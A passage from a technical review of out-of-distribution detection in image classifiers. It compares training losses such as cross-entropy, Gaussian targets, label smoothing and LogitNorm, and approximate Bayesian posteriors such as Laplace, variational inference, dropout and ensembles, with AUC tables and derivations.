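Maximum probability and maximum logit can each detect unfamiliar images that the other might miss. Under variational matching with ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, a familiar image that hits its targets has a top logit of −0.36, nine others at −7.30, and a maximum probability of 0.99. An unfamiliar image with a top logit of −0.4 and the others at −4 would have a maximum probability of only 0.80, but almost the same maximum logit as the familiar image. One with a top logit of −2 and the others at −7.30 would still have a maximum probability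 of 0.96, but its maximum logit would be 1.64 lower than the familiar image's.

If the appendix is right, the experiment compares the losses fairly under one score, but that score is not the maximum predictive probability, so we would not know how large the loss is for the maximum probability.

### Settings that may favor cross-entropy

Bui chose $\alpha$, the small prior count given to every class, by the likelihood on the training data, and reported log-normal matching at 0.01, Laplace matching at 0.05, and the other two schemes at 0.1. The appendix gives results for all three values. For ResNet-18 they were as follows, where the ceiling is the top probability when every logit equals its target:

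| Training loss | $\alpha$ | Ceiling | Calibration error (ECE) | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUC | SVHN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | | None | 0.040 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| One-hot regression | | 0.232 | 0.690 | 91.2 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Log-normal | 0.1 | 0.746 | 0.217 | 93.6 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Log-normal | 0.05 | 0.884 | 0.087 | 93.8 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| Log-normal | 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.034 | 93.8 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
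| Laplace | 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.394 | 92.2 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Laplace | 0.05 | 0.700 | 0.251 | 92.2 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Laplace | 0.01 | 0.918 | 0.072 | 90.5 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Variational | 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.040 | 93.7 | 79.6 | 81.1 |
| Variational | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.057 | 93.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Variational | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.271 | 91.2 | 69.5 | 77.7 |
| Moment | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 92.4 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
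| Moment | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.049 | 88.5 | 77.2 | 85.0 |
| Moment | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.166 | 37.5 | 63.1 | 45.4 |

Laplace matching can do better than the main comparison shows. With $\alpha=0.01$ instead of 0.05, it trails cross-entropy by 5.8 points rather than 7.7 on CIFAR-100, and by 3.4 rather than 9.1 on SVHN. Test likelihood also improves for both network designs. Bui notes that training and test likelihoods tend to go together, so one might have expected the stated rule for choosing $\alpha$ to select 0.01. The reported values of $\alpha$ all have the highest test accuracy for their scheme, with one tie, but this may be a coincidence.

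Better choices of $\alpha$ would narrow the gap but not close it. Bui tried 13 Gaussian settings, including one-hot regression, on two architectures and two OOD datasets. Cross-entropy had the higher average AUC in all 52 comparisons. The closest setting was Laplace matching with $\alpha=0.1$ on VGG-11, which scored 85.7 on SVHN against 85.8 for cross-entropy.

The training recipe is a more serious concern. Bui describes one recipe for all six losses, but a learning rate that suits cross-entropy may be far too high or too low for another loss. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tuned the learning rate separately for each of four losses. On CIFAR-10 they settled on 0.1 for cross-entropy and 0.005 for triplet loss, a twentyfold difference. (Triplet loss trains a network to place images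 of the same class closer together than images of different classes.)

The training recipe seems to have hurt one-hot regression. Its ResNet-18 was 2.4 points less accurate than the cross-entropy one, whereas Hui and Belkin found that squared error matched or beat cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks, even when both losses had the same number of training passes. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* reports that on CIFAR-10, squared error was about as accurate as cross-entropy for residual networks and more than a point better for wide ones, but the squared-error networks used evenly spaced class targets instead of one-hot labels.

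Poor training is a less convincing explanation for log-normal and variational matching, because both were slightly more accurate than cross-entropy under the same recipe. But a recipe that gives good accuracy may not be the best for detection, so separate tuning might still recover some of the lost detection performance.

### Accuracy, calibration and the quality of the fit

Bui does not test any explanation for the losses, but the results are detailed enough to rule several out.

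Lower accuracy is an obvious candidate, since a network tends to give its own mistakes low scores, and those images are then easy to confuse with unfamiliar ones. The size of the effect follows from splitting the familiar images into those that the network classifies correctly, a share $a$, and the rest:

$$\text{AUC}=a\,\text{AUC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Across the 56 ImageNet networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the maximum probability had an average AUC of 90.7 when the familiar images were correctly classified and 67.7 when they were misclassified. If the same 23-point gap applied here, the 2.4-point drop in accuracy from cross-entropy to one-hot regression would lower AUC by only about half a point, but AUC actually fell by 8.0 and 9.3 points.

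Log-normal matching shows even more clearly that accuracy is a poor guide to detection among networks that train successfully. Its ResNet-18 was 0.26 points more accurate than the cross-entropy one, yet its AUC was 8.7 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 9.9 points lower on SVHN. Accuracy does matter when training fails, as it did for moment matching at $\alpha=0.01$, where the network mislabeled most CIFAR-10 images and ranked SVHN images slightly higher in confidence. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, detection improved with accuracy up to the level of a standard network (a rank correlation of 0.38), then declined very slightly as accuracy rose further (−0.08).

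Calibration does not explain the detection results either. Variational matching had the same calibration error as cross-entropy, 0.040, and log-normal matching had a smaller one. One-hot regression's probabilities were far too low, which gave it a calibration error of 0.690, but it detected CIFAR-100 images about as well as the well-calibrated schemes.

The ceiling on confidence is a closely related possible cause of the loss in detection, and log-normal matching comes close to a controlled test of it. As $\alpha$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the ceiling rises from 0.746 to 0.988 and the calibration error shrinks from 0.217 to 0.034, while accuracy barely changes. The AUC on CIFAR-100 rises only from 78.4 to 78.8, as expected, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

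Rounding does not explain the worse detection either. The largest gap between targets in the main comparison is 10, under moment matching, and a gap of that size is too small to make 32-bit probabilities round to 1.

The loss in detection does not seem to come simply from the Gaussians approximating the softmax likelihood badly. If it did, a better approximation should detect better, but on ResNet-18 one-hot regression, which is not designed to approximate the softmax likelihood, had a higher AUC than log-normal matching on both OOD datasets. The more careful schemes recovered most of the calibration and some of the accuracy that one-hot regression lost, but very little of the lost ability to detect CIFAR-100 images.

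The targets matter when they are extreme. For the same $\alpha$, Laplace and variational matching weight the errors identically and differ only in the targets. At $\alpha=0.1$, the wrong classes have a target of −2.3 under Laplace matching and −7.3 under variational matching, and the AUCs on CIFAR-100 are 79.2 and 79.6. At $\alpha=0.01$, the targets are −4.6 and −54.6, and the AUCs are 81.7 and 69.5. Targets that require very large gaps between logits thus seem to damage detection even when accuracy stays above 90%. This explains the worst variational result, but not the loss that remains when the targets are moderate.

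The relative weight of the errors might also matter. Under Laplace matching, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the correct class's weight from 11 to 101 times that of each wrong class. With this change, AUC on SVHN rises from 77.9 to 84.7 for ResNet-18 but falls from 85.7 to 84.2 for VGG-11, so no simple rule about the weights fits both architectures.

### Squared error toward fixed targets

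Cross-entropy keeps pushing the correct logit up, so the most recognizable images can reach higher logits than the rest. The Gaussian losses all penalize a logit for overshooting its target, so squared error keeps the correct logits of familiar images near a common level. Training doesn't include unfamiliar images, so nothing constrains their logits. If an unfamiliar image resembled some class closely enough to reach that class's target, it would score about the same as a typical familiar image, and which of the two ranked higher would be almost a matter of chance.

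To estimate roughly how common such images would need to be, suppose a share $q$ of the unfamiliar images had scores indistinguishable from those of familiar ones, and the detector ranked every other pair correctly. The AUC would then be $1-q/2$. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy AUC of 87.5% corresponds to a $q$ of 25%, and the variational AUC of 79.6% to 41%. Real scores do not divide this neatly, but the drop in AUC is about what we would see if another sixth of the CIFAR-100 images became indistinguishable from familiar ones.

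This explanation would apply to either of the scores that Bui names, because the targets fix both the level of the top logit and the gaps between logits that determine the maximum probability. The explanation also fits the observation by Pearce and colleagues that familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, a difference that a penalty on large logits could reduce. Similarly, *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that strong regularization, such as training on blends of two images, narrowed the distribution of the maximum logit and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

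It remains a hypothesis because Bui's tables contain only average AUCs, not the distributions of the logits. One could test it on networks trained with other losses.

### Evidence from squared-error losses

Changing the loss does not usually affect detection as much as this drop of 7 or 8 points. Genç and colleagues trained ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses under the OpenOOD protocol. The losses were cross-entropy, triplet loss, average precision loss, which trains the network to rank images of a class above all others, and prototype loss, which compares each image's features with a learned center for each class. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the near AUCs lay between 87.9 and 88.9 and the far AUCs between 91.0 and 92.3. Cross-entropy was the most consistent across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, though not the best on CIFAR-10. The comparison does not isolate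 the effect of the loss, because triplet loss used its own distance-based score.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared squared error directly with cross-entropy, and its results are consistent with Bui's. Squared error was 6.74 percentage points worse at OOD detection and 17.71 points worse at generalizing to other datasets. It also made more errors on the training classes. These results make it less likely that the drop in detection is specific to Gaussian matching, but squared error was sensitive to the training settings, so it is unclear how much of the drop better tuning would remove.

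Both losses in that comparison produced strong *neural collapse*, in which the features of each class shrink toward a single point late in training. Collapse alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the losses.

Squaring the error is not harmful in itself. The *Brier loss* applies squared error to the probabilities after the softmax:

$$\ell_{\text{Brier}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)^2$$

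where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the correct class cannot overshoot its target, and the loss always pushes the correct logit up, as cross-entropy does. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares the two on CIFAR-10 networks with five random seeds each. The maximum probability had an AUC on CIFAR-100 of 86.6 with the Brier loss and 86.1 with cross-entropy. Whatever harms detection in Gaussian training must therefore involve the fixed targets for the logits, or the way training behaves with such targets, rather than the square.

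Pulling features toward a fixed point has had mixed results. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty on the squared distance between an image's features and the center of its class, makes detection worse. The prototype loss of Genç and colleagues includes a similar penalty, but its AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.4 points below cross-entropy's on the near group and 0.3 points above it on the far group. They gave the penalty a weight of just 0.01, so the harm may come only from a stronger pull. In Wang and Xiao's terms, tighter classes help only if they correct more pairs than they spoil.

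### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is the well-studied method most similar to the Gaussian targets. It keeps the cross-entropy loss but mixes the one-hot label with an even split over the $K$ classes. With a mixing weight $\varepsilon$, the target probability is $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ for the correct class and $\varepsilon/K$ for every other class. For ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the correct logit is $\log 91\approx4.5$ above the others. Beyond that gap, training pushes the correct logit back down, but the gradient on that logit never exceeds 0.09, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows with the distance from the target.

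If overshoot penalties harm detection, label smoothing should too. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smoothing worsened detection at every value of $\varepsilon$ tested, and more so at larger values, even though it improved accuracy and calibration. Bui found the same combination with log-normal matching, but the label smoothing loss contains no Gaussian approximation.

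Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, worked out how smoothing can spoil the ranking. Their task was to reject misclassified images by their maximum probability, but the derivation concerns the logits and does not depend on the task. Let $\bar\pi_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an image. Subtracting the slope of the ordinary loss from the slope of the smoothed one leaves

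$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{smooth}}}{\partial f_k}-\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial f_k}=\varepsilon\Big(\bar\pi_k-\frac1K\Big)$$

A positive value means that smoothing pushes the logit down. For the predicted class, $\bar\pi_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right. With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the extra downward push on the top logit is 0.17 when the prediction is 95% likely to be right and 0.08 when it is 50% likely. Among predictions with similar confidence, smoothing therefore suppresses those more likely to be right more strongly, and those less likely to be right move up in the ranking.

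The effect extended to unusual inputs. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and examined the 10% of images with the highest confidence. Sketches made up 13% of that group for a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 26% for one smoothed with $\varepsilon=0.3$. The number of misclassified sketches in the group rose from 74 to 647. The sketches are a covariate shift rather than new classes, but the result shows that the smoothed network gave relatively higher scores to images unlike its training data.

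Much of the lost information remained in the logits. At the same maximum probability, the smoothed networks gave misclassified images a higher top logit than correctly classified ones. Xia and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum probability with a score computed from the logits. They subtracted the average logit from each one, then divided the largest result by a measure of the results' overall magnitude. This score largely restored the ranking for smoothed networks and made little difference for ordinary ones. Detectors that use features directly may not be harmed at all. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that a nearest-neighbor detector worked better on networks trained with label smoothing.

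The Gaussian-trained networks could likewise have features that still distinguish unfamiliar images, even though the score no longer does. Scoring images by nearest-neighbor distance in feature space would test this without retraining.

### Logit normalization

LogitNorm also removes the reward for ever-larger logits, but it improves detection on CIFAR-10. During training, it divides the logits by their length and a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

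$$\ell_{\text{LogitNorm}}=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)\big)}{\sum_k\exp\!\big(f_k/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)\big)}$$

The logits (10, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) both become $(1, 0, 0)/\tau$, so they have the same loss, and scaling up the logits does not reduce it.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, compared it with cross-entropy on four training sets, always using the maximum probability as the score. They also proposed a variant, ELogitNorm, which divides by the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. The AUCs were:

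| Training data | Group | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
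| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

LogitNorm raised the far AUC on every training set. It raised the near AUC on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on the other three. Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm squeezes the features into a few dominant directions, which may discard details that separate similar classes. LogitNorm also lowered accuracy, from 95.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10, so these are further cases of a less accurate network detecting better.

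The CIFAR-10 results contradict the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a loss spoils detection whenever it stops rewarding larger logits. LogitNorm and the Gaussian replacement may affect detection differently because LogitNorm ignores the length of the logits, while a Gaussian target sets it. Under LogitNorm, the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images can still differ in length. Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two features so that they could plot them, and found that the house numbers gathered near the origin. Their analysis suggests that LogitNorm strengthens this tendency.

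The penalty for overshooting a fixed logit target is therefore the most plausible cause of the drop in detection that Bui measured. The main alternative explanation is an unsuitable training recipe. One experiment could distinguish the two by training on the same Gaussian targets with and without the penalty for a correct logit above its target or a wrong logit below its target, and tuning the learning rate for each version of the loss. If detection recovered only when the penalty was removed, the penalty would be the cause. If tuning alone restored detection, the Gaussian targets would be much less harmful than they appear in the published results.

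## How approximate posteriors change the maximum probability

An approximate posterior usually keeps the softmax likelihood, whereas training on Gaussian targets changes what a network learns from each label. The posterior changes how many settings of the weights contribute to a prediction. Averaging predictions over these weight settings tends to lower the maximum probability, but this improves detection only if it makes unfamiliar images rank lower relative to familiar ones.

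### From uncertain weights to lower confidence

Many approximate posteriors are Gaussians over the weights, with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain how to turn such a Gaussian into uncertainty about the logits. Close to $\hat w$, the network is roughly a linear function of its weights:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;\hat w)+J(x)(w-\hat w)$$

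Here $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the logits have the distribution

$$\mathcal N\big(f(x;\hat w),\;J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}\big)$$

The mean is the output of the network with weights $\hat w$. The variance depends on the image through $J(x)$. Suppose a logit is one weight times a feature whose value is 2. If the weight has mean 2 and variance 5, the logit has mean 4 and variance $2^2\times5=20$.

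With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap $t$ between the logits and reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A gap of 4 gives a probability of 0.982. If posterior draws of the gap are spread symmetrically around 4, the average probability is below 0.982, because a draw of 8 raises the probability only to 0.9997, while a draw of 0 lowers it to 0.5.

The average has no closed form, but the *probit approximation* comes close. It replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, scaled to have the same slope at zero, because that function has an exact average over Gaussian inputs. Converting the result back to a sigmoid gives, for a gap with mean $m$ and variance $v$,

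$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

At $m=4$, the confidence is 0.98 when $v=0$, 0.95 when $v=2$ and 0.79 when $v=20$. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of $m$.

### When the ranking changes

If $v$ is the same for every image, the formula divides every gap by the same number. Each score falls, but a larger gap still gives a higher score, so every pair of images keeps its order and the AUC does not change. This also holds for the exact average. A posterior can therefore correct a network's overconfidence without improving detection.

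With three or more classes, the extended formula divides each logit by its own $\sqrt{1+\pi v_k/8}$. If the variances are equal across images and classes, this is the same as dividing every logit by a single temperature, about 3 for $v=20$. A temperature can reorder images, as it does in ODIN. But the uncertainty in the weights for a particular image can affect the ranking only if the variance differs between images or classes.

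The following two-class examples show what different variances can do to a pair of images:

| Familiar image | Unfamiliar image | Confidence without averaging | Confidence with averaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=4$, $v=20$ | $m=5$, $v=20$ | 0.982 and 0.993 | 0.793 and 0.843 | Still in the wrong order |
| $m=4$, $v=2$ | $m=5$, $v=20$ | 0.982 and 0.993 | 0.952 and 0.843 | Corrected |
| $m=4$, $v=20$ | $m=3$, $v=2$ | 0.982 and 0.953 | 0.793 and 0.904 | Spoiled |

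A slightly larger variance on the unfamiliar image may not be enough to correct the pair. In the second row, the variance would have to exceed 4.6.

The third row can occur in practice because the variance depends on the length of the feature vector. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, the variance is $v=z^{\top}\Sigma z$, so doubling the features $z$ quadruples it. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. If $\Sigma$ were equally wide in every direction, unfamiliar images would tend to have smaller variances, the opposite of what the detector needs.

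A useful posterior is narrow in the directions that training features often take and wide in the others. An image with an unusual combination of features then gets a large variance even if its feature vector is short. Approximations differ in how well they preserve this shape.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. It measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights and fits a Gaussian there. A sharply curved direction gets a small variance, because moving along it would quickly spoil the fit to the training data. A flat direction gets a large one. The usual formula is

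$$\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_n J(x_n)^{\top}\Lambda_n\,J(x_n)+\frac1\alpha I$$

where $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits of training image $n$, and $\alpha$ is the prior variance of each weight.

With a million weights, $\Sigma$ would have a trillion entries, so most users simplify it further. Daxberger and colleagues describe three common options. A diagonal version treats all weights as independent. A Kronecker-factored version builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, which keeps some of the correlations within the layer. A last-layer version treats all the earlier weights as fixed.

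The Laplace approximation keeps the curvature around one solution. It drops every other solution and any lopsidedness in the posterior.

The last-layer version also cannot separate two images with the same features, since they have the same logits and variance. Pearce and colleagues attributed about three quarters of a CIFAR-10 classifier's shortfall in AUC to this feature overlap. If that estimate is right, modeling uncertainty in the last layer alone can recover only a small part of the shortfall, unless training with it also changes the features.

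A Gaussian posterior does help far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input drives an ordinary ReLU network's confidence toward 1. With a Gaussian posterior, the logit gap and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the scale in the last linear region, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the gap starts at $m=4$ with variance $v=20$, the confidence never rises above 0.81. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022) point out in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* that this guarantee covers only the distant limit, not outliers close to the training data.

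### Sampled and linearized networks

The same posterior can detect out-of-distribution inputs well or badly, depending on how predictions are computed from it. The obvious method is to draw weights from the Gaussian, run the full network with each draw and average the probabilities. The alternative is to use the linear approximation of the network for prediction also.

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) compares a network with its linearized version on a problem with one input. The labels are 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and the model has two parameters, a slope and a shift. Nearly all of the true posterior lies on positive slopes, but the Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and spreads into negative ones. A network with a negative slope predicts the labels in reverse, so including such networks in the average pulls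 the predicted probabilities toward 0.5. The linearized model uses a linear approximation around the trained weights, so the same sampled weights distort its predictions much less.

Their explanation is that the usual curvature formula leaves out the network's second derivatives. The formula therefore describes the linearized network, so the posterior it produces is for that network, not the original one.

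They tested both methods on image classifiers with a Kronecker-factored posterior. The detection score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, not its maximum probability:

| Prediction method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Fashion MNIST accuracy | AUC, Fashion MNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.9 | 79.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 |
| Sampled networks | 21.7 | 68.9 | 84.4 | 94.5 |
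| Sampled, with a narrower posterior | 80.8 | 78.3 | 91.2 | 94.7 |
| Linearized network | 81.4 | 84.3 | 92.3 | 95.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the sampled networks were right only 22% of the time. Their average cross-entropy on test images was 2.11, close to the 2.30 of a model that gives every class a 10% probability. Their predictions for CIFAR-10 images were almost as spread out as those for SVHN house numbers. Using the same trained weights and posterior, linearizing the network raised the AUC by 15.4 points over sampling and by 5.1 over the single network.

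A narrower posterior restored the accuracy of the sampled networks but left their AUC slightly below the single network's. On Fashion MNIST, sampling lowered accuracy by 7 points but raised the AUC 8 points above the single network's, which contradicts the paper's statement that sampling consistently gave the worst detection.

Calibration was again a poor guide to detection. On CIFAR-10, linearizing raised the calibration error from 0.066 to 0.084. A related Gaussian process version, built from 3,200 training images, had an error of only 0.017 but a lower AUC than the linearized network (82.0 against 84.3).

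These CIFAR-10 networks were far less accurate than OpenOOD's standard networks, which reach 95% accuracy. Even the linearized AUC is below the 91.5 that OpenOOD's networks reach on SVHN with the maximum probability. The experiment is strong evidence that sampling can ruin a Laplace posterior, but weaker evidence that linearizing would improve a well-trained modern network.

### Mean-field variational inference

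*Variational inference* chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. The *mean-field* version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Training adjusts all the means and variances to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{q(w)}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the labels, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior. Maximizing their total is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$, where $p$ is the posterior. Unlike the Laplace approximation, this changes training, so the network usually ends up with different weights.

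Mean-field inference keeps a mean and variance for each weight but drops all correlations between weights, which can remove the information that detection needs. When two features almost always appear together in the training images, the data determine the sum of their weights well, but not each weight separately. If each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, a familiar image with features (2, 2) has a logit variance of 0.8, because the errors in the two weights nearly cancel. An unfamiliar image with features (2.83, 0), a vector of the same length, has a logit variance of 8.

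The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 0.19, so both images get a logit variance of 1.52. With a mean logit gap of 4 for both images, the full posterior gives a confidence of 0.97 for the familiar image and 0.88 for the unfamiliar one, while the mean-field posterior gives 0.96 for both. A diagonal Laplace approximation also fails to distinguish the two images.

*Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) describes a similar effect in its review of earlier work. Mean-field posteriors can express uncertainty outside the training data but not in the gaps between its clusters. An unfamiliar image whose features fall in such a gap could keep a high score.

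Mean-field inference can still help when training images are scarce. Raina and Schmah started from an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and gave it 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a mean-field posterior whose prior came from the pretrained weights. None of their scores was the maximum probability itself:

| Score | AUC on SVHN | AUC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
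| Entropy, fine-tuned network | 90.8 | 82.7 |
| Entropy, mean-field posterior | 91.1 | 83.4 |
| Maximum logit, fine-tuned network | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| Maximum averaged logit, mean-field posterior | 93.0 | 84.8 |
| Mutual information, mean-field posterior | 79.0 | 78.4 |

On SVHN, the AUC for entropy rises by 0.3 points, about one standard error for an AUC measured on 5,000 images per group. The gains for the maximum logit are larger. Accuracy also rose, from 86.1% to 88.0%, which may account for a little of the improvement.

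Mutual information, which measures only disagreement between the sampled networks, did much worse than entropy. Its AUC was only 61 on scenes and 56 on textures, two other OOD sets. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior. The disagreement between samples carried little information about which images were unfamiliar, so most of the detector's success must have come from the uncertainty in each network's own predictions.

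The benefit was much larger for small networks trained from scratch on handwritten digits. With 1,000 training images, the entropy's AUC, averaged over four OOD datasets, rose from 73 to 92. Accuracy also rose, from 88% to 95%, so the ordinary network was a weak baseline.

### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on at test time, runs each image through the network several times and averages the probabilities. Each pass switches off a different set of units, and the resulting networks together serve as an approximate posterior.

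Dropout preserves some variety around one solution. The user sets the amount of noise through the dropout rate, and with a fixed rate more training data does not reduce it. Suppose dropout acts on the features entering the last layer, switches each off with probability one half and doubles the rest. The variance of a logit is then

$$v=\sum_i (w_i z_i)^2$$

where $w_i z_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. If 16 features contribute 0.25 each, the logit is 4 and its variance is 1. If two features contribute 2 each, the logit is again 4, but its variance is 8. In a two-class network, the averaged confidence is about 0.97 for the first image and 0.87 for the second.

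This could help with an unfamiliar image that contains one or two patterns typical of a class but lacks the rest, but it could hurt with a familiar image that the network recognizes by a single strong feature. Longer feature vectors also give a larger variance, which again lowers the scores of familiar images more. Another weakness, which Mitros and colleagues report from earlier work, is that dropout can be more confident midway between two clusters of training data than at their centers.

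The number of passes also matters, because with few passes, chance alone can reverse the ranking of two images whose scores are close. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses 10 passes for both dropout and variational inference, while Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of weights. If a class's probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 0.095 after 10 passes and 0.013 after 500.

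### Deep ensembles

*Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2021) describes a deep ensemble as a mixture of point masses, one at the solution reached from each random start. The mixture can include very different solutions, which a single Gaussian cannot, but it leaves out the spread around each solution and weights them all equally, whatever their share of the posterior. The random starts are also not guaranteed to cover the posterior well. If the true posterior had one peak and a long tail, every ensemble member could end up near the peak.

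Averaging the members' predictions lowers the maximum probability only to the extent that the members disagree, so an ensemble cannot detect an unfamiliar image that every member confidently assigns to the same class.

Tiulpin and Blaschko tried to improve coverage by training ensemble members one after another and penalizing each new one for agreeing with the earlier ones on artificial noise. They used mutual information as the score. With 11 members trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUC over ten OOD datasets rose from 92 to 95 for one architecture and by one point for each of two others. Four of the ten datasets were synthetic noise, which resembles the inputs used for the penalty, so the gain on photographs alone may differ. Training took up to 1.9 times as long.

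These approximations differ in how closely their predictions match those of HMC, the reference method for the true posterior. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) measures this with total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for predictions with no overlap. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average distance was 0.39 for a single network, 0.38 for a last-layer Laplace approximation, 0.31 for a deep ensemble and 0.28 for Monte Carlo dropout. The last-layer Laplace approximation was therefore barely closer to HMC than the single network was.

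An ensemble's advantage over other approximations also appears in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026). Its predictors return a set of probability distributions rather than one, so the results do not measure the maximum probability. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the predictor labeled CreEns had an AUC of 91.7 on CIFAR-100 and 97.0 on SVHN, while the one labeled CreBNN had 86.7 and 89.2. If CreEns is an ensemble and CreBNN a Bayesian neural network, as the labels suggest, the ensemble did better by 5 points on CIFAR-100 and nearly 8 on SVHN.

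### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10

Mitros and colleagues found clear gains over a single network. They used a wide residual network and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through in its later stages. The AUCs below use entropy:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUC on CIFAR-100 | AUC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.1 | 86.3 | 89.7 |
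| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.2 | 89.9 | 96.3 |
| SWAG | 96.5 | 91.9 | 98.6 |

Averaged over 12 pairs of training and OOD datasets, dropout raised the maximum probability's AUC by 2.6% relative to the single network, and SWAG raised it by 6.1%. The paper doesn't report how much AUC varied between training runs, but the SVHN gains of 6.5 and 8.9 points are large compared with the standard deviation of 2.5 points that Fang and colleagues found between seeds.

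A more recent comparison has mixed results. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on Fashion MNIST, with three seeds each. The OOD data were SVHN and EMNIST (handwritten characters). The Bayesian methods averaged 64 predictions per image. The experiments section does not name the OOD score.

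| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUC, Fashion MNIST against EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, SGD | 90.9 | 86.4 | 76.7 |
| Single network, AdamW | 87.2 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Variational, mean weights only | 89.2 | 83.0 | 78.7 |
| Variational, averaged | 89.9 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.3 | 84.7 | 82.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 90.9 | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| SWAG | 91.8 | 87.9 | 73.1 |

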